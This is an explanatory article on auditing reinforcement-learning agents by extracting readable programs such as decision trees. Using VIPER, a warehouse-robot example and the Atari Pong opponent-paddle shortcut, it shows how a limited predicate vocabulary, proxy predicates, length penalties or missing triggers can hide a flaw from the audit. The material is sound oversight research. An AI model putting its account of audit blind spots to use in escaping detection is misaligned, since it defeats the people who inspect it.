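# How the choice of predicates limits what program-extraction audits of agents can detect

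## How a policy becomes a readable program, and where the predicates come in

Program extraction is a technique for inspecting artificial agents that learned their behaviour by trial and error. It fits a readable program, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short piece of code, to what the agent does. People read this program because they cannot usefully read the agent itself, and when they read it to look for flaws, they are auditing the agent.

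The trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning. At each moment the agent is in some *state*. In the arcade game Pong, the state is the position and speed of the ball and the two paddles, or the screen image that shows them. The agent picks an *action*, such as moving its paddle up, receives a reward or a penalty, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action for every state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and its numerical weights don't show why the agent moved its paddle up.

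*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a readable policy. One is to train the policy in readable form from the start. The other is to keep the network unchanged and fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. The survey covers papers up to 2024 and counts 34 works that use surrogates, half of them with decision trees.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, list several uses for such programs, including formal verification, detecting misaligned behaviour, and finding out which features matter to a policy. Regulation is another reason to want them. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, point to Article 13.3 of the EU AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to cover information relevant to explaining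 its output. On verification, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, asked how far one can disturb a Pong state before the chosen action changes. Computing the answer for a decision tree took under three seconds per state. For a neural network, a specialised verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth.

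### The VIPER procedure

That 2018 paper introduced VIPER, an extraction algorithm that researchers still build on or use as a baseline. VIPER needs the trained agent, a simulator to run the agent in, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. V(s) is the same estimate when the agent chooses its own action in s.

1. Run the agent for a number of games and record the states it passes through.
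2. Label each recorded state with the action that the agent takes there.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum runs over all available actions. This is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Draw a training set from the recorded states in proportion to the weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that splits the data again and again, each time on one feature.
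5. Run the tree in place of the agent, record the states that the tree reaches, label them with the actions the *agent* would take there, add them to the earlier ones, and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 for Pong, with ten recorded runs in each) VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weights in step 3 keep the tree small. Suppose the worst move loses 0.1 points when the ball is far away and 2 points when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The second state then appears twenty times as often in the training set, so the tree's splits go mainly to states where a bad move loses more points. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, compared with 7,967 nodes using DAgger, the older algorithm that lacks the weights.

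Step 5 is included because an imitator's mistakes lead it to states the agent never visits. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a half-finished driving program that steers into a wall. The network never does this, so recordings of it don't show what to do next to a wall. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, Kohler and colleagues found that imitators trained only on the agent's own states did worse than imitators also trained on the states they reached themselves. However, *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) points out that the agent may act badly in states it seldom meets, and the imitator then learns from bad labels. For an auditor that is arguably no loss, since the label still records what the agent would do there, but the paper does not discuss audits.

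The smallest tree in the VIPER paper plays cart-pole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A tree with one test and two outcomes earned the full reward. A tree of that size looks like this, with a test made up for illustration:

```
pole's angular velocity > 0 ?
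    yes: push the cart to the right
    no:  push the cart to the left
```

The first line tests a *predicate*, a yes-or-no or numerical statement about a state. "Obstacle ahead" and "distance to ball" are both predicates. The *vocabulary* of an extracted program is the set of predicates, features and objects it is allowed to use. In cart-pole, the vocabulary is the four numbers.

More recent methods keep the outline of this procedure but change parts of it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues handle continuous actions, such as an exact amount of throttle, by putting a small linear formula at each leaf of the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes how to prune trees after fitting them. In *RevengeBench* (2026), the extractor is a language model that writes code to reproduce behaviour it has observed. The paper describes recovery by current models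 as "substantial but far from solved".

### Where a person sets the vocabulary

The cart-pole simulator supplies the vocabulary, but a screen image doesn't come with one. A tree that tested single pixels would be useless to a reader, so somebody first has to turn the image into things with names, which takes several decisions. These decisions are easiest to see in the SCoBots of Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. SCoBots are game-playing agents that work in stages, each of which a person can inspect.

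The first decision is which objects to extract. For Pong, the candidates are the ball, the two paddles and the displayed scores, and a user may exclude the scores as irrelevant. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree used only the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the player's own paddle. (They call this a seven-dimensional state, though it comes to eight numbers.) It left out the opponent's paddle, which Delfosse and colleagues later found Pong agents relying on.

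A SCoBot then gets the properties of each object: its class, its coordinates now and one step earlier, its height and width, its most common colour and its orientation. Which properties are useful depends on the game. Colour is useless in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it separates the vulnerable ghosts from the dangerous ones.

Relations between objects have to be listed separately. SCoBots use a fixed set of functions for this, including distance, distance along one axis, speed and velocity. A user can delete a function or forbid it for a particular pair of objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. If someone has supplied the difference between the ball's and the paddle's vertical coordinates as a feature, a tree can test "the ball is above my paddle" with one split. If it has only the two separate coordinates, it needs many splits and can still only approximate the test.

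The easiest decision to overlook is whether to include history. A tree that receives only the present state cannot test what happened ten seconds ago. Velocity, acceleration and jerk provide a little information about the recent past, as do a SCoBot's previous coordinates. Verma and colleagues let their driving programs sum past sensor readings, but only the latest five. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from teams of simulated drones and included two features that summarize history: the reward over the last five steps and the variety of the last five moves.

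Someone may also choose how finely to divide each quantity. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), for example, divides the state space into bins and reports policies as rules over them, using the same bins for every agent so that the rules are comparable. In most of the work covered here, people make these choices by hand, though some methods leave part of the job to an algorithm.

### Vocabulary and grammar

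A second set of restrictions, the *grammar*, governs how the program may combine its predicates and how long it may get. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) print a complete small language in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Its vocabulary lets a program look up the object at a given square, compare it with a wall or an empty cell, and compare coordinates. Its grammar lets the program join these tests with "and", "or" and "not" and put them into an if-clause. One of their example programs checks a square for a wall, turns left if it finds one and otherwise goes forward. They remark that such building blocks are straightforward to define on a grid but hard to define when the state is an image.

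Verma and colleagues' driving programs have a tighter grammar. The racing simulator offers up to 89 sensors, and the researchers fixed the vocabulary by choosing 29 of them. They then wrote a "sketch", a template that every program must fit, in which conditions on the current sensor readings switch between standard feedback controllers. For the accelerator, the search found a program that uses two of the 29 sensors. It sets one target engine speed if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and a slightly lower one otherwise.

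One can also change the grammar without changing the vocabulary. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes, and it needs a staircase of many splits to approximate a slanted boundary. The trees of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues test weighted sums of features, of the form w·x ≤ b, so they can represent the same slanted boundary with a single split. The resulting program uses the same features and is shorter, but its individual tests are harder to read.

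Restricting a program's length has the most obvious drawback, since a shorter program is easier to read but can match the network less closely. When Farooq and Iqbal allowed 15 levels of questions, their trees had about 1,800 tests per drone; with 20 levels they had about 4,200. A reader can follow any one decision through a tree that size but can hardly take in the whole tree. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* shows the same tradeoff on the task of swinging up a pendulum. After four rounds, the search found a one-line formula that did the job. By round 56, it had a 121-token program that resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better and was much harder to read.

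### Fidelity, and the states it refers to

"Resembled the network more closely" needs a measure, and the usual one is *fidelity*: the share of sampled states in which the extracted program chooses the same action as the agent. If D is the sample, π the agent's policy and T the program, then

fidelity = (number of states s in D with T(s) = π(s)) / (number of states in D).

When actions are continuous, the program can't be expected to match the policy's action exactly, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use an error measure such as the mean squared difference between the two actions.

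Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Trees fitted on the drones' raw observations (14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing) reached 78.2%. Trees fitted on 50 hand-designed features reached 97.9% and used between 32 and 38 of them. The features probably helped in two ways. Some, such as the distance to the nearest target, save the tree from having to approximate them with many splits on the raw numbers. Others, such as the messages a drone receives from its neighbours, add information that the network uses but the 14 numbers lack. This explanation is an inference from their list of features, not a result they report.

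Fidelity is always measured on a particular sample of states. The states may come from games the agent played, from games the program played, or from artificial states near those the agent visits, and the three samples can produce different figures. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show where the disagreements are. Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme example, a corridor where the best route runs left and then turns down just before the end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every state but one, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

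An extracted program can earn a high reward without doing what the agent would do. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and the tree played perfectly in tests. A verification tool then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree swings the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. The researchers wanted a safe tree to replace the network, so they repaired the tree. An auditor of the network would have had to replay the position on the network before reporting a fault.

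### Agents trained on the vocabulary, and agents described in it afterwards

Extraction looks much the same whatever inputs the agent has, but the inputs matter a great deal for an audit. In one setting, the agent trains on the same vocabulary that the extracted program uses. The network that plays cart-pole receives the same four numbers as the tree. A SCoBot's network receives the list of objects, properties and relations, never the image, and the researchers convert the network into a tree after training. Such an agent can't use anything outside the vocabulary because it receives no other input.

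In the other setting, the agent trains on pixels or text, and somebody describes its policy with predicates afterwards. The full Pong experiment with VIPER worked this way. The network took screen images as input, while the tree that imitated it took numbers describing the ball and one paddle. Saulières describes a similar method that fits a tree to the sprites in a game image and their positions. Such an agent can use anything in its input, whether or not the predicates cover it.

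Farooq and Iqbal's drones also belong here, although the description is close to what the network uses. The network weights incoming messages by learned attention, and the trees receive those attention weights rounded to four levels.

The vocabulary can be pruned before or after training. If a user of SCoBots deletes the opponent's paddle before training, the agent has to play without information about it. An auditor who deletes it after training changes only the description of the agent. The finished trees may be identical in both cases, so the auditor needs another source to find out what input the agent had.

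## A worked example of a flaw that no program can state

If an agent has inputs that the vocabulary leaves out, some of its behaviour may be impossible to write down in that vocabulary. We can count exactly what is lost in a small invented example. A delivery robot drives around a warehouse. Its policy is a neural network that receives a camera image and picks one of two actions, drive or stop. The policy is deterministic, so the same image always leads to the same action. Its flaw is that the robot ignores obstacles when the floor tile in front of it is red.

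An auditor who doesn't know about the flaw records 10,000 states and the robot's action in each.

| Situation | Robot stops | Robot drives |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, floor tile not red | 1,980 | 0 |
| Obstacle ahead, floor tile red | 0 | 20 |
| No obstacle ahead | 0 | 8,000 |

The auditor's vocabulary has a single predicate, "obstacle ahead", which has the same value in the first two rows of the table.

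### Why the best program scores 99.8%

Write φ(s) for the list of values that the predicates take in state s. For the robot this list has one entry, yes or no. A *cell* is a set of states with the same φ(s), so the log has two cells, one with 2,000 states and one with 8,000. A program over the vocabulary receives φ(s) and nothing else. Its action is therefore some function f of that list, T(s) = f(φ(s)), and it follows that

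if φ(s) = φ(s′), then T(s) = T(s′).

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls a policy "φ-measurable" if it depends on the state only through φ. The grammar makes no difference, because even a program with a thousand nested if-clauses about "obstacle ahead" treats all 2,000 obstacle states alike. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that an agent cannot learn a good policy if its abstract states cannot represent one. By the same reasoning, an auditor cannot extract a flawed policy that the vocabulary cannot represent.

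One can also calculate how well the best program will do. Let P(z, a) be the share of logged states that lie in cell z and in which the agent takes action a. A deterministic program has to pick one action f(z) for each cell. (Some verification methods instead keep every action that the agent might take there.) In cell z the program then agrees with the agent on a share P(z, f(z)) of the log, and its fidelity is the sum of these shares. The choice in one cell doesn't affect any other cell, so the best program picks the agent's most common action in each, which gives

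highest possible fidelity = Σ_z max_a P(z, a).

For the robot, the obstacle cell contributes the larger of 0.198 and 0.002, and the other cell contributes 0.8. The ceiling is 0.998, or 99.8%, and this program reaches it:

```
obstacle ahead ?
    yes: stop
    no:  drive
```

The extracted program describes a robot that works properly. It differs from the real robot in only 20 states, but those are all the states in which the real robot drives at an obstacle.

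The same bound is known from work on decision trees, where it is stated in mistakes instead of agreements. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) call it the equivalent points bound in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. If several samples have the same features but different labels, any classifier makes at least as many mistakes on them as there are minority labels. They adapted the bound from earlier work on rule lists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) gives the same reason for it, that a rule list must assign one label to all the samples in such a set. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) has a version for numerical outputs, where the best prediction under squared error is the mean. Suppose the robot's network output a speed of 0 metres per second in the 1,980 states and 1 metre per second in the 20. The best single prediction for the cell would be 0.01 metres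 per second, which a reader would take to mean that the robot stands still.

The bound still applies if states where mistakes do more harm get more weight. The VIPER algorithm of Bastani and colleagues weights states this way when it fits a tree, and the formula holds if P(z, a) stands for a share of the total weight. If each of the 20 collision states counted a hundred times, they would outweigh the other 1,980, and the best program would drive on at every obstacle. It would then get the 1,980 wrong, and no other choice of weights would get both groups right.

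### Fidelity where the robot fails

The corridor example showed that a policy can match another in almost every state and still fail. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a program for Ms. Pac-Man that matched the agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. The mismatches may also cluster in one group of states. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured this for models that classify people. In one dataset, a sparse decision tree imitated the original model less well for one sex than for the other. The gap was 8.1%, while the original model's own performance differed between the sexes by only 3.6%.

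In that study the researchers knew which groups to compare. The robot's auditor has no predicate for red tiles and so can't request the fidelity on them. But the auditor may have a record of collisions, and can calculate the fidelity on those states alone, which is 0 out of 20. This check is easy, and it works because the collision record contains information that the vocabulary lacks.

### A proxy predicate

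Suppose the auditor, looking for something to add, notices that many of the collisions happened near the loading bay. "Near loading bay" is true in 25 of the obstacle states, including all 20 with a red tile. In the other five the floor is grey and the robot stops. The new predicate splits the obstacle cell in two. Away from the bay there are 1,975 states, and the robot stops in all of them. Near the bay it drives on in 20 states out of 25, so the best program is now

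```
obstacle ahead ?
    no:  drive
    yes: near loading bay ?
        yes: drive
        no:  stop
```

The program agrees with the robot in 8,000 + 1,975 + 20 = 9,995 states, a fidelity of 99.95%. It gets all 20 collisions right, so it passes the check that the first program failed. However, the robot's decisions don't depend on whether it is near the loading bay. "Near loading bay" is a *proxy predicate*, one that correlates with the quantity the agent uses and stands in for it in the program. An auditor who believes the program might close the bay to robots, and the collisions would resume as soon as someone laid red tiles in another corridor.

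According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), explanation models often depend on different variables than the model they explain because the variables are correlated. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that this can happen even when the two models make almost identical predictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a significant coefficient for race after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A linear model can't represent that curvature and could use race to make up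 for it. She claims only that ProPublica's model couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race.

A proxy is less of a danger when the right predicate is also available. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) imitated a Chicago police risk score using all 16 features in a public dataset. The police had stated that the score uses eight of them. The imitation gave weight to those eight and practically none to the others, which included race and sex, although some of the unused features helped predict the real outcomes. The robot's auditor would also avoid the proxy if the vocabulary included "floor tile is red". A tree that tests this predicate reaches 100% and no longer tests for the loading bay.

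### What disagreement inside a cell proves

The ceiling falls below 100% exactly when the log contains *within-cell disagreement*, meaning that the agent takes different actions in states that the vocabulary treats as identical. For a deterministic agent, a single pair of such states proves that the vocabulary is incomplete, because if the robot's action depended on φ(s) alone, it would be the same for every state in a cell. The auditor can find these pairs by sorting the log by cell and looking for cells with more than one action, without knowing the missing predicate or fitting a program.

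One can summarize the disagreement in a single number, the conditional entropy of the action given the cell. It measures how uncertain one remains about the action, on average and in bits, after learning the cell:

H(A | Z) = −Σ_z Σ_a P(z, a) log₂ P(a | z).

With "obstacle ahead" alone, the cell of 8,000 contributes no uncertainty because the robot always drives there. The obstacle cell splits 99% to 1%, which has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and it makes up a fifth of the log, so the total is about 0.016 bits. Without any predicate the uncertainty about the action is 0.72 bits, so the predicate removes nearly all of it. For a deterministic agent, though, any value above zero proves that the vocabulary omits something the action depends on. The number is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is getting better. Adding "near loading bay" reduces it to 0.0018 bits, a ninth of its earlier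 value, but the program goes from omitting the cause to giving a false one.

Looking at the cells one at a time is more useful. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity at a single leaf of a tree as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same answer as the tree there. For the program with the loading bay, the leaf for obstacles near the bay has a fidelity of 80%, and the other two have 100%. The five states in which the robot stopped near the bay are the evidence against the loading bay as the cause. An auditor who goes back to the recordings and compares those five with the other 20 may well notice the floor.

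The auditor should also check that the predicate values are correct before concluding that the vocabulary is the problem. If the software that computes "obstacle ahead" had reported 20 obstacles that weren't there, the log would contain the same disagreement, but the robot would have done nothing wrong.

The states that predicates must distinguish depend on whose actions are being described. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) state as a natural condition that two states with different optimal actions should differ in at least one concept (their word for a yes-or-no predicate). They also bound the reward an agent loses when its concepts merge states of different value. For an audit, the condition must hold for the actions the agent actually takes, including its mistakes. The best possible robot stops at every obstacle, whatever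 the colour of the floor, so "obstacle ahead" satisfies the condition for optimal actions but omits the floor-colour predicate that describes the flaw. This is an inference about audits, which Raman and colleagues do not discuss.

### When there is no disagreement, or it proves nothing

The proof holds only for a deterministic agent. Many trained policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes, as the cart-pole network of Bastani and colleagues did. Suppose a second robot stops at any obstacle with probability 0.99 and otherwise drives on. In 2,000 obstacle states it will drive on about 20 times, so its counts per cell will look like the first robot's, even though "obstacle ahead" is a complete vocabulary for it. To tell the two robots apart, the auditor can repeatedly put the robot back into one of the states where it drove on. The first robot will drive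 on every time, and the second about once in a hundred. If the auditor can read the network's probabilities, comparing them is better, because two states in the same cell with different probabilities prove that the vocabulary is missing something, even for an agent that acts at random.

If a proxy matches the true predicate perfectly, an audit has no disagreement to find. Had "near loading bay" been true in exactly the 20 red-tile states and in no other obstacle state, the program that uses the loading bay would have 100% fidelity and zero conditional entropy but still be wrong about the cause. Adding the true predicate to the vocabulary would not help, because both predicates would fit the log equally well. Jong and Stone (2005) describe this situation in a footnote to *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. They call a variable irrelevant if an agent can act optimally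 without it, and they point out that when a relevant variable appears twice, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are relevant. An auditor who deletes predicates one at a time and checks whether fidelity drops would therefore conclude that neither the floor nor the bay matters.

Only an intervention test, in which the auditor changes one thing in the environment and watches the robot, can distinguish the two. The auditor could lay a red tile in a corridor far from the bay, or cover the red tiles at the bay with grey ones. The location matters because a variable may be relevant in some states and irrelevant in others. In Jong and Stone's example of a simulated taxi, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the car. Similarly, floor colour affects the robot only when there is an obstacle ahead, so an auditor who lays red tiles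 in an empty corridor will see nothing unusual.

The trigger may also be absent from the log. Suppose one state in 10,000 has an obstacle on a red tile. If the auditor draws 10,000 states independently, the chance that none of them has the trigger is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Consecutive states from one run resemble each other, so the chance is usually higher with recorded runs. In a log without the trigger, the agent stops at every obstacle, so the program "stop at obstacles" has perfect fidelity on that log.

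Finally, disagreement can disappear because the cells are too small. If a tree can test the distance to the obstacle in millimetres, each of the 2,000 obstacle states may have a different distance and so form its own cell. The ceiling on fidelity for this log is then 100%, and a large enough tree can reach it by listing the 20 distances at which the robot drove on. That list doesn't help predict what the robot will do in new states. With numerical predicates, the auditor has to group the values into bins before looking for disagreement, or measure fidelity on states not used to fit the tree.

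### Missing predicate, missing data or too short a program

When an extracted program disagrees with the agent, the vocabulary isn't necessarily to blame. One can divide the error into two parts:

1 − fidelity = (1 − ceiling) + (ceiling − fidelity).

The first part of the error comes from the vocabulary, and no program can remove it. The second comes from a program that is too short, from the grammar, or from a search that missed the best program. The auditor can find the ceiling just by counting actions per cell. With both "obstacle ahead" and "near loading bay" available, the ceiling is 99.95%. A program limited to one test reaches 99.8%, so 0.15 percentage points of its error are due to its length and 0.05 to the vocabulary.

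A penalty on length can hide the flaw even when the vocabulary is complete. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues finds the tree that minimizes the share of misclassified samples plus a penalty λ for each leaf. Adding the test "floor tile is red" to the robot's tree adds one leaf and corrects 20 mistakes in 10,000 samples, or 0.2%. If the penalty is half a percentage point per leaf, the best tree omits the test, and the auditor again reads "stop at obstacles". Lowering λ enough brings the test back, but no value of λ helps when the predicate is missing.

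It isn't always obvious which of the two problems a new feature solves. The feature in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) mainly reduces the number of splits a tree needs, as some of the drones' hand-designed features do. It combines position and momentum, and a tree using it performed well at a depth of only seven tests. Adding it to a tree that already has both numbers makes the tree shorter but doesn't let it distinguish any more states, whereas adding "floor tile is red" separates states that the tree couldn't tell apart.

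Missing data is the remaining possibility. This happened in *ReShap* (2026), which fitted several kinds of readable model to Atari agents. For one training method, the recorded runs in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner contained fewer than two distinct actions, so the researchers couldn't fit a logistic regression, one of their models. If the agent takes the same action throughout a log, no predicate correlates with its behaviour. Adding predicates won't change that, so the auditor has to put the agent into other situations.

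Tan and colleagues could imitate COMPAS only poorly, and they examined all three explanations for this. Their typical error (root mean squared error) was about 2 points on COMPAS's scale from 1 to 10.

- A more flexible model didn't help. The error was 2.11 for a linear model, 2.01 for a readable additive model and 2.02 for a random forest, a large collection of trees that nobody could read.
- More data hardly helped. Adding 3,000 people lowered the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.
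- They trained a second model to predict actual rearrests from the same data. The people for whom it was wrong tended to be those for whom the imitation was wrong too, with a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13. In the three other datasets they audited, this correlation was close to zero.

Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacks important features that COMPAS uses. The first two comparisons also apply to agents, although they did not study any. With only "obstacle ahead" as input, neither a random forest nor a model given ten times as many states of the same kind can exceed 99.8%. The third comparison would probably fail, because it detects a missing feature only if that feature also helps predict the correct outcome, and the colour of the floor does not help predict whether a robot *should* stop. Many flaws likewise consist in relying on something irrelevant to the task.

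### When the missing quantity lies in the past

So far the robot has reacted to what is in front of it. Suppose instead that it remembers crossing a red tile and ignores obstacles for the next three seconds. The collisions now happen on grey floor. Even if the auditor adds "floor tile is red" to the vocabulary, the 20 states will remain in the same cell as the 1,980. The missing predicate is "crossed a red tile in the last three seconds", which describes the robot's past rather than the present scene. The limit, the ceiling and the proof from disagreement all still hold if we replace the state s with everything that the robot has seen so far.

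One can test whether the past matters by checking whether it improves predictions. Mysore (2026) does this for an agent's observations in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear model then predicts the remaining error, once with and once without the two preceding steps, and the score is the proportion by which those steps reduce the error. An auditor could use the same method to predict the agent's next *action*, though Mysore doesn't propose this.

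The method isn't reliable yet. Mysore added noise whose value at each moment depended on its previous value, and strengthened this dependence in steps. The score rose as it should in seven of 16 combinations of task and training method. It fell in eight, mostly in tasks with few observed quantities, where the random forest had already learned the pattern that the second model was supposed to find. A low score on a simple task would therefore be weak evidence that the past is irrelevant.

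A high score would also be ambiguous. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) explains that when part of the environment is hidden, past observations stay informative, however many are included, because they carry information about the hidden part. The original robot has no memory, but if the vocabulary lacks floor colour and includes "near loading bay", knowing that the robot was near the bay a second ago may still help to predict that it will drive on, because it is probably still on the red tiles. The auditor can rule out memory by checking that the network receives one image at a time and stores nothing. If the network does have a memory, the auditor can clear it and put the robot in front of the same obstacle again. If the robot now stops, it was reacting to something it had seen earlier.

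## Atari Pong: a program that exposed reliance on the opponent's paddle

The auditor in the hypothetical warehouse example lacked the predicate needed to detect the robot's flaw. Delfosse and colleagues read an extracted tree and found a similar but real flaw in agents that play Atari Pong. They could detect it because their vocabulary happened to include the quantity the agents relied on.

### From the screen to the tree

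A SCoBot works from a list of objects and the relations between them. In these experiments the list came from OCAtari, a tool that reads objects from the game's memory with almost no mistakes. The fixed set of functions includes distance, speed, velocity, the projection of one object onto another's path, the midpoint between two objects, the name of an object's colour, and a filter that keeps only the objects nearest to the player. A neural network with two layers of 64 units chose the actions, and after training the researchers used VIPER to turn it into a decision tree.

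They trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, using three random seeds per game and 20 million frames per run. For comparison, they trained ordinary pixel agents, which receive the last four screen frames in black and white. By their account, the SCoBots did at least as well as the pixel agents in every game. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the pixel agents 16.4, while a human player scored 14.6 and random play −20.7. Both kinds of agent would have seemed satisfactory to anyone judging by the score.

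Outside Atari, an auditor can rarely read the objects from memory, so the researchers also trained the neural version of SCoBots on object lists with errors. Each object had a 5% chance of being missing, and positions had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. These errors noticeably lowered the score only in the game Kangaroo.

### A test on the wrong paddle

For any state, a reader can follow the path through the tree and see which tests led to the action. In one state of Skiing, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag exceeded 15 pixels, a sensible reason. In the Pong state that Delfosse and colleagues show, the path tested the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed to largely ignore the ball.

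An agent can rely on the opponent's paddle because the game steers that paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6% (Pearson) or 99.5% (Spearman, which compares ranks). An agent that lines its own paddle up with the opponent's is therefore nearly lined up with the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen, but they did not test this.

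One can estimate how far off such an agent would be. The paddle's vertical position ranges from 34 to 190. If the ball's height varies evenly over the same range, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. Predicting one quantity from another with correlation r leaves a typical error of √(1 − r²) standard deviations. For r = 0.996 that comes to about 4 pixels, and the paddle is 16 pixels high. An agent that knows only where the opponent is will thus usually still hit the ball. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

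A path through the tree in one state is weak evidence about a whole policy, though, and the tree only imitates the network. The researchers therefore then tested the agents in altered versions of the game.

### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

In one intervention test, *NoEnemy*, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, *LazyEnemy*, the opponent returns the ball and then stays still while the ball flies towards the agent. An agent that follows the ball should be able to return it in both tests.

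In NoEnemy, the SCoBots and pixel agents trained on ordinary Pong both dropped to the level of random play. Pixel agents trained with a different algorithm, DQN, dropped about as far. Although the researchers had no tree for the pixel agents, the SCoBot's tree gave them a hypothesis about those agents too.

Earlier importance maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such maps are a common way to show which parts of the screen most influence the chosen action. To a human observer, this pattern looks like good play, since someone trying to get the ball past an opponent has to watch all three. The opponent's paddle did matter, but a map can only mark places on the screen. It can't represent "the vertical distance between the two paddles", so it can't distinguish an agent that aims away from the opponent from one that copies the opponent.

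Delfosse and colleagues report the drop to random play only for NoEnemy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports LazyEnemy scores for pixel agents trained with six different algorithms. The scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarter of the games.

| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
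|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

LazyEnemy is arguably the more convincing test. If an object that was on the screen throughout training vanishes, an agent might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. In LazyEnemy, every object looks the same as before, and only the opponent's movement changes.

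The IMPALA agent's score hardly dropped, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. Training on ordinary Pong can therefore lead an agent to rely on the opponent, but it doesn't have to, so an auditor can't assume that findings about one Pong agent hold for another.

### Why the flaw was readable

The tree could test the distance between the paddles because somebody had included the opponent in the list of objects. Without the opponent on that list, the tree could not have shown that the agent relied on it, although this is an inference that Delfosse and colleagues do not draw. An auditor choosing objects to describe a pixel-trained Pong agent might leave out the opponent's paddle, because returning the ball seems to require knowing only where the ball is going and where one's own paddle is. Bastani and colleagues left it out of their Pong tree, which therefore couldn't have shown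 whether their network relied on the opponent.

If the vocabulary included only the ball and the agent's own paddle, a tree would test whether the ball is above or below the paddle. That test would match the agent almost as well as the true rule. By the estimate above, the ball's height and the height inferred from the opponent's paddle differ by about 4 pixels, and the two rules call for different actions only when the agent's paddle is between those heights. Most of the tree's errors would therefore occur when the paddle is already nearly in place. An auditor would expect errors there anyway, because a small tree is imprecise near the boundary between "up" and "down". The auditor would probably blame the tree's size and report that the agent follows the ball.

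In the warehouse example, the proxy predicate was the loading bay, which at least suggested that something was wrong. In Pong, the proxy would be the ball, which people hope the agent is using, so its presence in the program would not suggest a problem.

The auditor could still detect the problem by recording states from LazyEnemy. While the opponent stands still, the ball moves away from the opponent's height, so a tree that follows the ball and an agent that follows the opponent will often choose different actions, and fidelity would be far lower than on states from ordinary Pong. As with the robot's collision record, the auditor would be using information from outside the vocabulary.

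The correlation of over 99% was measured in games played by a random agent, and it may be lower in the audited agent's own games. A good agent wins points with shots that the opponent fails to reach, and at those moments the opponent's paddle is not level with the ball. An auditor should therefore measure the correlation in the agent's own games, where a lower value would make the two rules easier to tell apart.

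### Removing the opponent before and after training

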